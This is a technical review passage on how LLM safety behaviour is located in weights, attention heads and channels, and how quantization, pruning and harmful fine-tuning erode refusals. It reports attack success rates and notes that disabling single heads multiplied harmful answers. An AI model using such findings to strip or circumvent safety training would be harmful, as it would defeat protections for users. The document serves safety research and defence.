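If safety had a fixed location, any reasonable set of harmful prompts should lead to the same weights. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* using published methods for locating safety weights. With each method, they used ten sets of harmful prompts. They measured overlap as the number of weights selected with all ten sets, divided by the number selected with at least one. A value of 1 means the selections are identical.

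SNIP and Wanda select individual weights, SafeNeuron selects whole rows or columns of a matrix, and NLSR selects entries of LoRA matrices, which are small trainable additions to a frozen model. Wanda scores a weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input activation. Li and colleagues also repeated each comparison after removing the weights that the same method selected for ordinary, harmless prompts. Ranges in the table cover different cut-offs for how many weights to select.

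| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.29–0.42 | 0.28–0.42 | – | 0.30–0.42 | 0.35–0.46 |
| SNIP, ordinary weights removed | 0.17–0.24 | 0.15–0.24 | – | 0.20–0.26 | 0.21–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.57–0.72 | 0.55–0.70 | – | 0.56–0.69 | 0.57–0.69 |
| Wanda, ordinary weights removed | 0.27–0.35 | 0.25–0.33 | – | 0.28–0.37 | 0.26–0.37 |
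| SafeNeuron | 0.62 | – | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| SafeNeuron, ordinary weights removed | 0.16 | – | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| NLSR | – | – | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| NLSR, ordinary weights removed | – | – | 0.08 | 0.001 | 0.09 |

Li and colleagues call the overlap low to moderate, but a ten-way overlap is a strict measure because it counts only weights that all ten sets of prompts select. Suppose each set selects 100 weights, 80 shared by all ten sets and 20 unique to that set. The overlap is then 80 ÷ (80 + 10 × 20) = 0.29, the lowest SNIP value for Llama 2 7B, even though 80% of each selection is stable. If the remaining weights recur in some of the other selections, the same overlap implies a smaller stable share, but no less than about 31%. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have essentially no weights in common.

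The second measurement fits less well with the idea of a dedicated safety region. In the same example, 36 of the 80 stable weights also matter for ordinary prompts. Removing them lowers the overlap to 44 ÷ 244 = 0.18, the value Li and colleagues found for SNIP at that cut-off. Much of the stable part therefore seems to support the model's general abilities, which is plausible because a model has to understand a request before it can recognize it as harmful.

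The overlap that remains depends on the prompts. Nine of the ten prompt sets came from one source and had nearly identical content. With SafeNeuron on Llama 3 8B, adding the last of these nine reduced the overlap by 3.3%, while adding the tenth, from another source, reduced it by 23.7%. When each set covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, SNIP and Wanda selected more similar weights for more similar topics, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. The correlation was weaker for SafeNeuron, at 0.12 to 0.28.

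Whole layers may be more stable than weights. A fourth method, SafeLayer, looks for consecutive layers where harmful and harmless prompts begin to produce different activations. Li and colleagues found that these layers were consistent across ten sets of prompts, but they could not reproduce the method's second stage, which is meant to find the exact boundaries.

Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the low overlap: safety may depend on different weights for different inputs, it may occupy an area without sharp edges, or other weights may take over when someone blocks the selected ones. They caution that their results concern the methods' consistency and do not refute their usefulness. The models also differ in developer, size and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of architecture. Apart from NLSR's failure on Mistral, each method gave fairly similar values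 for all the models it covered. If a model has no fixed set of safety weights, its architecture cannot determine that set, but it could still influence which layers or types of matrix matter most.

### Restoring safety after quantization

Quantization changes nearly every weight slightly, so it is another way to test whether a chosen subset of weights matters. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repaired quantized models by updating only the weights with the highest SNIP scores. They trained the quantized model to prefer the original model's answers to its own, and recomputed the scores periodically because the ranking shifts during training.

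In their ablation, they varied the share of weights that the repair could change in a 4-bit version of Llama 2 7B.

| Share of weights updated | Successful attacks | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| None | 42.2% | – |

The top 20% of weights account for about 70% of the improvement, and a full repair took about 60% of the weights, so the repair does not need every weight but does need a large share of them. The 42.2% in the last row only shows the model without any repair, although Chen and colleagues treat it as proof that identifying the critical weights is essential. They do not test repairing a random 20% or 60% of weights, so the ablation cannot separate the benefit of choosing the right weights from the benefit of updating more of them.

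A second experiment, which skipped the training and kept the critical weights in 16 bits, has the same problem. In one test, the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B fell from 42.4% to 25.0%, about the same as before quantization. By default, the method treats 60% of the weights as critical, and keeping that many in 16 bits would probably help even if they were chosen at random. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) also protects the top 60%.

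### Attention heads and sinks

Researchers can test a head more directly than a weight by switching it off. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a score called Ships, the average drop in the probability of refusal across harmful prompts when one head is disabled. A search procedure then adds heads one at a time to find the set with the largest combined score. According to *SafeSeek*, safety often depends on a small subset of heads. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which disabling a single head made harmful answers 16 times as frequent. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that a small fraction of heads in reasoning models work against refusal.

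*Surgery* connects heads to attention sinks, whose strength depends on attention design. For each head, Liu and colleagues measured the average attention that other tokens give to the sink token. They did this for harmful prompts followed by harmful answers, and again for harmful prompts followed by refusals:

sink divergence = attention to the sink with harmful answers − attention to the sink with refusals

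About half the heads have positive divergence and half have negative. Liu and colleagues propose that the positive heads are responsible for learning harmful behaviour during fine-tuning. But any quantity that varies around zero will have both positive and negative values, so the split alone is not evidence that there are two kinds of head.

The paper's other evidence for the hypothesis is also weak. With one existing defence, the number of positive heads in Llama 3 8B rose from 553 to 580, out of 1,024 heads, when the share of harmful training examples went from zero to half. The paper also reports an experiment that disabled heads from each group, but it contradicts itself about the result. According to the heading, disabling positive heads reduces harmful behaviour, but according to the description below it, harmful behaviour increases.

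The training method works well regardless. It adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

penalty = λ × average over heads of max(0, sink divergence)

Only heads with positive divergence contribute, so training pushes these heads towards the negative group. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples, of which 90% were mathematics problems and 10% were harmful. They then measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to new harmful prompts.

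| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best other defence | With the sink penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.6% | 14.8% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.3% | 9.5% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3% | 17.2% | 11.3% |

Accuracy on mathematics rose from 64.7% to 68.5% in Llama and changed by at most one point in the other two models. After training with the penalty, more than 96% of heads had negative divergence.

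This success does not show that sinks store safety behaviour, because a second penalty that ignores sinks worked almost as well. Liu and colleagues based it on the length of each head's activations, compared between harmful answers and refusals. At its best setting, it reduced unsafe answers to 9.4% in Llama and 11.6% in Gemma. The two measures put 508 of Llama's 1,024 heads in opposite groups, agreeing no more often than expected by chance. Since the penalties target largely different heads, the benefit may come from training the model to treat harmful answers and refusals differently, whichever heads do it.

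All three models use ordinary softmax attention, so the experiment did not vary the design that produces attention sinks. To test whether sinks affect how easily a model loses its safety training, researchers could train two versions of a model, one with gated attention, which removes most sinks, and one without, and then apply the same harmful fine-tuning to both.

### Localized or redundant?

The noise experiments suggest that a few weights carry most of the behaviour, while the overlap results suggest that many weights could do the same job. Gradient scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they tend to miss components that can substitute for each other. If either of two heads can trigger a refusal by itself, changing one has little effect, so both receive low scores even though the model needs at least one of them to refuse.

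Training a small set of weights can be enough to create safe behaviour. Qi and colleagues took Llama 3 8B before post-training and updated it 100 times on examples of refusals. Updating all the weights lowered the success rate of harmful requests from 41.2% to 4.0%. Updating only the top 1% by ESI lowered it to 5.2%, while updating a random 1% lowered it only to 32.7%. But ESI selects weights that can change the safety value quickly, so this result shows where refusal is easy to add. Ordinary post-training could still create it in other weights.

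Freezing the critical weights tests whether safety depends on them alone. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on news classification and allowed only the lowest-scoring 10% of weights to change. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 15.0% to 15.8%, while fine-tuning a random 10% raised it to 25.4%. However, 90% of the weights stayed frozen, far more than any proposed safety region. Other experiments had mixed results. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which freezing the safety region preserved safety and one in which it failed to stop fine-tuning attacks. This failure would be expected if changes to the remaining weights can also alter safety behaviour.

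The two accounts are compatible if refusal depends on many components but a few have much more influence than the rest. Two studies' results are consistent with this. Siu and colleagues found that a minority of blocks reproduced most of the effect of erasing the refusal direction. Cheng and colleagues found that steering a random half of the channels was nearly enough to induce refusal, but steering a well-chosen 5% also worked.

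### Weights that read outlier channels

Outlier channels could distort all these weight scores. The gradient of a weight is its input activation multiplied by the gradient at its output, summed over tokens. If a channel's activations are still 20 times the typical size after normalization, the weights applied to it tend to have gradients about 20 times as large. Those weights would then get high SNIP and ESI scores on almost any text, and Wanda scores depend directly on the activation. This could partly explain why the stable part of the safety selections overlaps so much with the weights selected for ordinary prompts.

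Qi and colleagues summed their scores by layer and matrix type. Summing them by residual channel instead, separately for harmful and ordinary prompts, would show whether outlier channels dominate both totals or have a particular role in safety.

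## Do safety-relevant channels overlap with outlier channels?

The available evidence doesn't settle whether safety behaviour depends on the same channels that hold the outliers. In the most direct attempt to find out, *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (June 2026), Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou rounded the keys and values of eleven chat models and inferred where safety behaviour is located from the loss of refusals. They conclude that it overlaps with outlier channels in some models and not in others. But none of the eleven shows the complete overlap that their theory describes, and the ranking of the models changes with the prompts.

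The study covers keys and values, so even a clear result would not show whether the refusal direction in the residual stream lies on channels such as 1415 in Llama 2 7B.

### Refusals lost to rounding

Xu and colleagues tested the models, which have 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 1,894 prompts from five collections covering harmful requests, safe requests that look harmful, and instruction-following tasks. Their main measure is the share of a model's refusals at 16 bits that turn into compliance after quantization. The WildGuard classifier classified each answer as a refusal or not, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 94% of a sample of 200.

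The table shows results for 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. Only the KV cache is quantized, and the weights stay at full precision.

| Model | Bits | Perplexity before and after | Refusal rate before and after | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 5.2 → 5.4 | 63.1% → 61.9% | 15.2% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 3 | 5.3 → 6.7 | 91.9% → 74.6% | 20.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 6.4 → 31.0 | 93.1% → 96.3% | 1.7% |
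| DeepSeek 7B | 3 | 6.9 → 62.1 | 93.8% → 47.7% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 6.5 → 44,985 | 99.0% → 10.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 7.7 → 2,589 | 99.0% → 8.1% | 91.8% |

Xu and colleagues present Mistral as their main example of a silent failure, because it lost 50 of its 328 refusals (15.2%) while perplexity rose by only 3%. However, it also started to refuse about 44 requests that it had previously answered, so its overall refusal rate barely changed. Rounding seems to have changed how Mistral responded to borderline requests in both directions. Yi is a better example, since its refusal rate fell by 17 points while perplexity rose by about a quarter.

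Qwen and Gemma lost nearly all their refusals, but only at settings that also ruined their general language ability. At 4 bits, Qwen also refused 97.2% of the safe requests in another dataset, so it could no longer tell safe requests from harmful ones. A loss of refusals in such a model is weak evidence about safety in particular.

The classifier can also label nonsense as a refusal. At 3 bits, Llama lost 18 refusals when only its keys were rounded, but 8 when both keys and values were rounded. Xu and colleagues examined 16 prompts where the two settings gave different results. The answers averaged 1,137 characters with only the keys rounded and 76 with both rounded, and the short answers were much less coherent. A more damaged model can therefore have a lower count of lost refusals.

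### How one channel sets the rounding step

Suppose a layer stores its keys with 3 bits, which allow 8 levels and therefore 7 steps between the lowest and the highest. If all channels share one scale, and the largest and smallest values in an outlier channel differ by 100, each step is 100 ÷ 7 ≈ 14.3. A channel whose values differ by at most 5 fits inside a single step, so most or all of its values round to the same number. With its own scale, that channel would have steps of 5 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.7.

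Xu and colleagues call the shared scale "per-tensor" quantization and the separate scales "per-channel" quantization. They compare the two in a measure called Per-Channel Reduction:

PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales ÷ refusals lost with one shared scale)

If a model loses 20 refusals with a shared scale and 5 with separate scales, its PCR is 75%. Separate scales should restore refusal if it depends on small channels, because those channels lose the most precision when an outlier makes the shared scale's steps coarse. If refusal depends on the outlier channels themselves, separate scales should make little difference.

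The paper derives a formula for rounding error that makes this idea precise. Let R be the largest range of any channel and Rc the range of channel c.

1. With b bits, a range of R has 2ᵇ − 1 steps, each of size R ÷ (2ᵇ − 1).
2. If values fall evenly between the levels, the error is equally likely to be anywhere from minus half a step to plus half a step. Its average square is then the squared step size divided by 12.
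3. With a shared scale, every channel has an average squared error of R² ÷ [12 × (2ᵇ − 1)²].
4. With separate scales, channel c has an average squared error of Rc² ÷ [12 × (2ᵇ − 1)²].
5. Averaging over the safety channels and dividing the second error by the first cancels everything except the ranges.

The result is

PCR of squared error = 1 − (average of Rc² over the safety channels ÷ R²)

If the outlier range is 100 and the safety channels all have a range of 5, separate scales remove 1 − 25 ÷ 10,000 = 0.9975 of the error, which is nearly all of it. If the safety channels have ranges of 95, separate scales remove 1 − 9,025 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.10 of the error.

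The formula is less exact for small channels because step 2 assumes that values spread over several levels. In the first example, every value in a channel centred on zero would round to zero. The average squared error would then be about 2 instead of the 17 that the formula implies, and the PCR would be 0.98. The conclusion is the same in this case, but the formula is only an approximation at the low bit-widths where models lose refusals.

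A second part of the theory is meant to explain why perplexity can miss a loss of safety. If rounding adds equal noise in every direction, a direction with a weak signal has a lower signal-to-noise ratio. Xu and colleagues state that safety features are 100 to 1,000 times as vulnerable as the activations overall. This figure comes from their assumption, which they didn't measure, that safety directions have between 0.1% and 1% of the average squared activation per dimension. In a layer where a few outliers account for most of the squared length, almost any ordinary feature would also be well below the average, so the argument isn't specific to safety.

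### Three failure modes

Xu and colleagues sort models into three failure modes, using PCR and a scan of the layers:

- In "outlier-crushes-safety", refusal depends on small channels and PCR is above 70%. Finer scales should repair the damage.
- In "outlier-as-safety", refusal depends on the outlier channels and PCR is below 30%. Finer scales should not help, so a developer should keep the most sensitive layers at 16 bits.
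- In "multi-layer dilution", many layers each contribute some of the damage, and repairing one of them is not enough.

Values between 30% and 70% count as a mixture of the first two modes.

The paper explains the second mode in two incompatible ways. According to the method section, a shared scale resolves outlier channels well, so separate scales add nothing. According to the conclusion, models with low PCR lose refusals because the shared scale resolves those channels poorly. Only the first explanation follows from the formula, but it leaves open why the model loses refusals at all. One possible reason is that 3 bits are too few even for a channel with a well-fitted scale.

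For the layer scan, Xu and colleagues quantized one layer at a time to 3 bits, kept the others at 16 bits, and tested each model on 63 prompts they had written themselves. The most sensitive layer was layer 0 in Qwen2.5 7B, layer 1 in DeepSeek and Gemma, layer 3 in Mistral 7B and Llama, and layer 31 of 48 in Yi 9B. Quantizing layer 0 alone removed 68.8% of Qwen's refusals, and quantizing any one of 33 layers in Yi removed more than 10%.

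On AdvBench, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and Llama had the same most sensitive layer as before. Yi's pattern of many sensitive layers disappeared, because disturbing any one layer removed at most 5.9% of its refusals. Yi had refused only 34 of the 63 prompts in the small collection, so four changed answers were enough to put a layer above 10%. The pattern could therefore reflect a few borderline prompts where almost any disturbance would change the answer, rather than a safety mechanism spread across the network.

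### The measured values

Each PCR value compares two counts of lost refusals at one layer. The counts in the table follow from the paper's percentages and the number of prompts each model refused at 16 bits. The last column shows how many layers each caused the model to lose more than 10% of its refusals in the scan.

| Model | Lost with a shared scale | Lost with separate scales | PCR | Sensitive layers |
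|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 of 56 | 0 | 100% | 0 of 42 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 4 of 46 | 0 | 100% | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 27 of 52 | 2 | 92.6% | – |
| DeepSeek 7B | 16 of 48 | 2 | 87.5% | 5 of 30 |
| Mistral 7B | 13 of 38 | 3 | 76.9% | 12 of 32 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 4 of 48 | 1 | 75.0% | 0 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 51 | 3 | 70.0% | 3 of 32 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 9 of 46 | 4 | 55.6% | 9 of 32 |
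| Qwen2.5 7B | 33 of 48 | 15 | 54.5% | 8 of 28 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 8 of 34 | 4 | 50.0% | 33 of 48 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5 of 34 | 3 | 40.0% | 19 of 32 |

No model falls below 30%, so the pure "outlier-as-safety" case does not occur. The lowest value in the paper's own summary is 50%, because the summary lists Mixtral at 88.9%. That figure is not comparable with the other values because it comes from a separate test with 200 AdvBench prompts. This test appears to quantize every layer, since Llama lost all its refusals in it but only 3.1% when Xu and colleagues quantized its most sensitive layer alone.

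Several values are based on very few prompts. Gemma's PCR of 100% comes from only three lost refusals, all of which separate scales restored. If they had restored only two, its PCR would have been 67%, and Gemma would have moved from the first failure mode to the mixed category.

The larger AdvBench collection gives more reliable figures for two of the models. On it, Qwen2.5 7B lost 427 of 515 refusals with a shared scale and 110 with separate scales, so its PCR is 74.2%, up from 54.5%. Mistral 7B lost 73 of 328 with a shared scale and 22 with separate scales, so its PCR is 69.9%, down from 76.9%, though another table in the paper gives 64.4%. Qwen now has the higher PCR, and both models have changed categories. Xu and colleagues use them throughout as their main examples of partial overlap and no overlap, respectively, so this reversal weakens the claim that PCR measures a fixed property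 of a model.

The researchers drew random sets of 20 AdvBench prompts to see how much the estimate varies. The median was close to the value for the full set, but for Mistral, the middle 90% of the estimates ran from 0% to 100%. They therefore recommend adding prompts whenever the uncertainty spans two categories.

### What else could produce the same PCR

The PCR formula compares the safety channels only with the single largest channel, so even an exact PCR would not show whether refusal depends on outlier channels. Suppose ordinary channels have a range of 5 and refusal depends on four channels with ranges of 100, 30, 30 and 30. All four are outliers, yet the PCR of squared error is 0.68. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in their proofs that a complete overlap guarantees a low PCR only if all the safety channels have ranges close to the largest.

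The number of lost refusals also need not fall in proportion to the squared error. Suppose a model stops refusing once random rounding noise exceeds a margin of 1. Reducing the noise's standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers the squared error by 31%, but it lowers the share of refusals lost from 4.8% to 2.3%, a drop of 52%. PCR therefore depends on how close the model was to changing its answers as well as on the channels.

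A result with system prompts suggests that such margins matter. When Xu and colleagues told the models to refuse harmful requests, Mistral's loss at 4 bits fell from 15.2% to 0.6%, even though the instruction's own keys and values were also quantized. The instruction could hardly have helped if rounding had destroyed the channels that refusal needs. However, the two figures are not fully comparable, because the instruction also made the model refuse more requests at 16 bits.

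Xu and colleagues do not compare the PCR for refusal with the PCR for another ability, such as arithmetic, which would be the most useful additional control. Separate scales reduce rounding error in any layer whose channels differ greatly in range, whatever those channels encode. If arithmetic had the same PCR as refusal at the same layer, PCR would reflect the layer's outliers rather than their relation to safety.

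### Rounding only some channels

The paper's most direct evidence comes from experiments that quantized some channels in the most sensitive layer and left the rest at 16 bits. Xu and colleagues defined outliers as the 5% of channels with the largest activations and compared them with randomly chosen channels. The table shows the refusals lost on AdvBench.

| Channels rounded to 3 bits | Qwen2.5 7B, layer 0 | Mistral 7B, layer 3 |
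|---|---|---|
| All, with a shared scale | 82.9% | 22.3% |
| All, with separate scales | 21.4% | 6.7% |
| Largest 5% | 16.1% | 6.1% |
| Random 5% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| All except the largest 5% | 75.1% | 15.2% |
| Random 50% | 49.3% | 10.4% |
| Smallest 50% | 0.0% | 3.7% |

In Qwen, the largest 5% of channels clearly matter more than a random 5%, which is the best evidence in the study that refusal depends on outlier channels. In Mistral, the difference is only 20 lost refusals for the largest channels against 10 for the random ones, and the confidence intervals overlap. On the small collection, Qwen is again the only model with a large difference, 31.2% against 6.2%. For most of the others, the two sets of channels differ by at most two lost refusals.

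Rounding only the 95% of Qwen's channels that are not outliers removed almost as many refusals as rounding all of them. Rounding the smallest half had no effect, so the important channels seem to be moderately large ones. This fits the idea that a coarse shared scale damages channels below the top 5%, although Xu and colleagues do not assign Qwen to that failure mode.

Their argument that it matters which channels are rounded, not just how many, uses the wrong comparison. They compare the loss from rounding all non-outlier channels (50.0% on the small collection) with the loss from rounding a random 5% (6.2%), but the first set has 19 times as many channels. Comparing the largest 5% with a random 5% is fair in this respect because both sets have the same number of channels.

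This control still doesn't match the size of the errors. If zero is one of the rounding levels, a channel with a range of 5 can never be off by much more than 5, while a large channel can have a large rounding error. The outliers may have done more damage because rounding changed them more. A better control would add noise of the same size to the outliers and to the random channels. Repeating both experiments with ordinary questions would then show whether any remaining difference is specific to refusal.

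### Keys, values and the refusal direction

Most of the damage comes from the keys. At 4 bits, Qwen lost 475 of its 515 refusals when only its keys were rounded, and 3 when only its values were. Xu and colleagues report that keys account for 76 to 102% of the damage in eight of the nine models they tested this way, with Phi the exception at 46%. This overstates the evidence. Gemma lost only one refusal in total, and Mistral Small lost two with rounded keys but none with both keys and values rounded, so its percentage can't be calculated. Mistral 7B lost 38 refusals with rounded keys and 29 with rounded values, both substantial shares of the 50 it lost with both rounded.

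The squared rounding error of the keys was also 4 to 87 times that of the values. The keys may therefore matter because they have larger outliers, which rotary position encoding helps to produce, and not because they play a special role in refusal.

To connect the rounding errors with refusal more directly, Xu and colleagues computed a refusal direction in the residual stream of Qwen and Mistral, at each model's most sensitive layer. They then measured how far the rounding error in the keys and values points along it:

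| | Qwen2.5 7B, layer 0 | Mistral 7B, layer 3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error along the refusal direction | 7.50 | 0.91 | 8.2 |
| Total length of the error | 131.7 | 29.2 | 4.5 |
| Share along the direction | 5.7% | 3.1% | 1.8 |

Most of the 8.2-fold difference that the paper emphasizes reflects Qwen's larger error overall. Relative to the error's total length, the component along the refusal direction is only 1.8 times as large in Qwen as in the other model. A comparison of two models cannot show that overlap with outlier channels explains this remaining difference.

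The measurement is also unclear. A token's residual vector in Mistral 7B has 4,096 entries and its key has 1,024, so a direction in one space can't be located in the other without a map between them. Xu and colleagues do not describe such a map. They also do not report whether erasing or adding these early-layer directions changes refusal, which is the test Arditi and colleagues used to select theirs.

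### Rotating the keys and values

If outliers cause the damage, removing them with a rotation before rounding should help. Xu and colleagues applied a *QuaRot*-style rotation to the keys and values of each attention head. The table compares the results at 2 bits with both sets of PCR values.

| Model | PCR, small collection | PCR, AdvBench | Refusals lost without rotation | Refusals lost with rotation |
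|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 76.9% | 69.9% | 80.2% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 73.3% | 58.1% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.5% | 74.2% | 80.2% | 92.4% |

With the PCR values from the small collection, the model with the highest PCR benefits most and the one with the lowest gets worse. Xu and colleagues take this to confirm that PCR reflects where safety is located. The pattern does not hold with the AdvBench values, because Qwen then has the second-highest PCR and Mistral the lowest. Gemma's AdvBench value of 100% is based on a single lost refusal.

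Rotation is reversible and preserves the whole signal, so only the rounding that follows can remove anything. This counts against the proposed explanation for Qwen's result, that rotation dilutes the outlier channels that carry its safety signal. At 4 bits, rotation reduced Qwen's loss from 90.3% to 78.6%, although the location of safety in the model had not changed. At 2 bits, Qwen's perplexity without rotation was already above 50,000, so the change from 80% to 92% may reflect how the classifier labels nonsense more than it reflects refusal.

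Gemma's complete recovery is strong evidence that outliers cause the damage to that model. It doesn't show that outliers damage safety in particular, because perplexity had also become much worse before the rotation, and the paper doesn't report perplexity afterwards.

Xu and colleagues also tested KIVI, a production method that gives each key channel its own scale. It did not increase the loss in any of the eight models they tried, and they count this as eight correct predictions, though any method with finer scales would probably pass that test. A more demanding test is whether models with a higher PCR recover more of their refusals. At 2 bits, the rank correlation between PCR and recovery is only about 0.14. DeepSeek has a PCR of 87.5% but recovered 22.1%, about the same as Qwen, while Mistral Small has a PCR of 75.0% and recovered 97.2%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that PCR does not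 reliably predict the size of the benefit.

The procedure can still help developers by quickly identifying a good repair. For Qwen at 4 bits, keeping layers 0 and 1 at 16 bits cut the loss from 90.3% to 1.9%, while giving each group of 64 channels its own scale cut it only to 88.2%. For Gemma at 2 bits, the group scales cut the loss from 92.0% to 2.7%, while protecting the first two layers cut it only to 79.2%. On OLMo-2 7B, which was not used to develop the method, PCR was 100% and the group scales removed all the loss on 200 new prompts. However, a repair can work without showing which channels refusal uses. The layer scan alone would also have identified Qwen's repair.

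*The Channel Geometry of Refusal* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou), a shorter account of the same experiments, attributes the differences between models to post-training rather than architecture.

### Refusal after weight compression

In studies of compressed weights, changes in the refusal direction itself also do not reliably explain the loss of refusals.

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) compressed Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They quantized the weights in some versions and pruned half the weights, by setting them to zero, in others. They then used Arditi and colleagues' method to search each compressed model for its refusal direction. A single direction still controlled refusal in every version.

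In all four quantized versions, the most effective direction came from the same layer and token position as before quantization. In four of the five pruned versions, the layer, the token position or both changed. Chhabra and Khalili report that this change is associated with lower safety. Pruning Llama 2 with the simplest method, which removes the smallest weights, raised the success rate of direct harmful requests from 16% to 60%.

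The two pruned versions of Llama 3 do not fit this pattern. In one, the best direction moved from layer 12 to layer 13, but direct requests still succeeded only 1% of the time. In the other, the direction stayed in place, but the success rate rose from 1% to 4% and the model was also weaker against three kinds of attack. The direction's position is therefore not a reliable sign of how much safety a model has lost. Because that position is a layer and a token, it also gives no information about channels.

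In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) looked for internal signs that could identify dangerous quantized models. The study combined six models of up to 7 billion parameters with several ways of storing the weights, for 51 combinations in total. In nine of them, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points even though a standard measure of text quality improved or stayed within two points of the original. A tenth case was slightly outside the two-point limit.

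Kadadekar then applied four probes to the 17 combinations that used either full-precision weights or one of two 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ:

- The change in the model's uncertainty about its first token did not distinguish dangerous models from the rest.
- The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of more than 0.97 with the original in every quantized model, including those that had lost most of their refusals.
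- Changes in how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy were also uninformative.
- Neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times the quantization error of other neurons, but this was true in general and not specifically in the dangerous models.

The second result is the most relevant to geometry. A refusal direction can keep its orientation while the model stops refusing, for instance because harmful prompts no longer move the activations as far along it. Cosine similarity does not measure length, so it would not detect this change. Kadadekar suggests measuring the direction's magnitude as a next step. With only 11 quantized models among the 17 combinations, the probes could also have failed to detect a moderate effect.

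The fourth result may involve outliers. Kadadekar defined safety-associated neurons as the 5% in each layer whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Neurons with large activations are more likely to show large differences, whatever they encode, so the safety-associated neurons' greater error could come from the size of their activations. Comparing them with neurons that have equally large activations but do not respond to harmful prompts would show whether the error comes from activation size or from the link to safety.

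Comparing the two 4-bit methods gives a rough check on whether refusal depends mainly on outlier channels. If it does, AWQ should preserve refusal better than GPTQ, because AWQ protects the weights that matter most for large activations. In the three models where both methods caused a hidden loss, refusal rates fell by 62, 23 and 16 percentage points with AWQ and by 68, 21 and 12 points with GPTQ. AWQ therefore preserved refusal better in only one of the three.

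## Does post-training decide where safety behaviour is placed?

Post-training affects how firmly a model refuses and how well its refusals survive later training. It may also determine which channels refusal depends on, but this remains an open question. Xu and colleagues attribute their results to architecture in one account and to post-training in another. No two of their eleven models share a base model, so their data cannot separate the effects of post-training from those of architecture or pre-training.

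### One study, two explanations

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* calls PCR, the share of lost refusals that separate rounding scales prevent, an "architecture-level property" rather than an artifact of one rounding method. The evidence is that PCR also seemed to predict the effects of KIVI and of rotating the keys and values. Even if those predictions were reliable, they would only show that PCR describes the model and not the rounding method. A model is the product of its architecture, pre-training and post-training, and agreement between rounding methods can't show which of these affects PCR.

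The ICML 2026 workshop abstract *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* concerns a different property, how concentrated or distributed refusal is. Xu and colleagues place models on a spectrum between the two and write that a model's position is "determined not by architecture but by the post-training recipe". The abstract mentions no experiment that supports this.

The longer paper does show that models differ in how many layers must be altered to damage refusal. The researchers rounded the keys and values of the first few layers to 3 bits and left the rest at 16 bits. The table shows the share of refusals lost on their small set of prompts.

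| Model | Layers in the model | First layer rounded | First five rounded | All rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 68.8% | 81.2% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80 | 2.8% | 55.6% | 88.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 32 | 4.3% | 67.4% | 91.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 18.4% | 63.2% | 60.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 18.8% | 21.9% | 68.8% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 48 | 14.7% | 14.7% | 70.6% |

Five early layers were enough to cause most of the damage in the first four models, but not in Mixtral or Yi. Mistral 7B and Mixtral behave differently even though they come from the same developer and have the same number of layers. They differ in both feed-forward design and training, so the comparison does not favour either explanation.

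The researchers also checked where each changed answer first differed from the original. At 4 bits, all 465 of Qwen2.5 7B's lost refusals changed at the first token. In Mistral 7B, 46 of 50 changed later, and the average position was between the seventh and eighth token. They take this as a sign that refusal is concentrated in Qwen and distributed in Mistral. But Qwen's perplexity was about 45,000 at this setting, so its answers would probably have changed at the first token on any prompt.

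According to the abstract, the spectrum also explains why some studies find one refusal direction and others find several. However, a single direction can persist in the residual stream through many layers, so the number of layers involved doesn't establish the number of directions. Arditi and colleagues found a single controlling direction in earlier Qwen and Yi models, whether post-training used example answers or preference optimization.

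### Pairs of related models

If a family's general design or its developer's usual recipe fixed PCR, small and large models from one family should have similar values. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* includes two such pairs. The table's second column gives PCR for the most sensitive layer. The third column comes from the separate test on 200 AdvBench prompts, which appears to round every layer. The last two columns show the effect of 4-bit rounding on all of AdvBench and on ordinary text.

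| Model | PCR, one layer | PCR, 200 prompts | Refusals lost at 4 bits | Perplexity at 16 and 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.5% | 51.5% | 90.3% | 6.5 → 44,985 |
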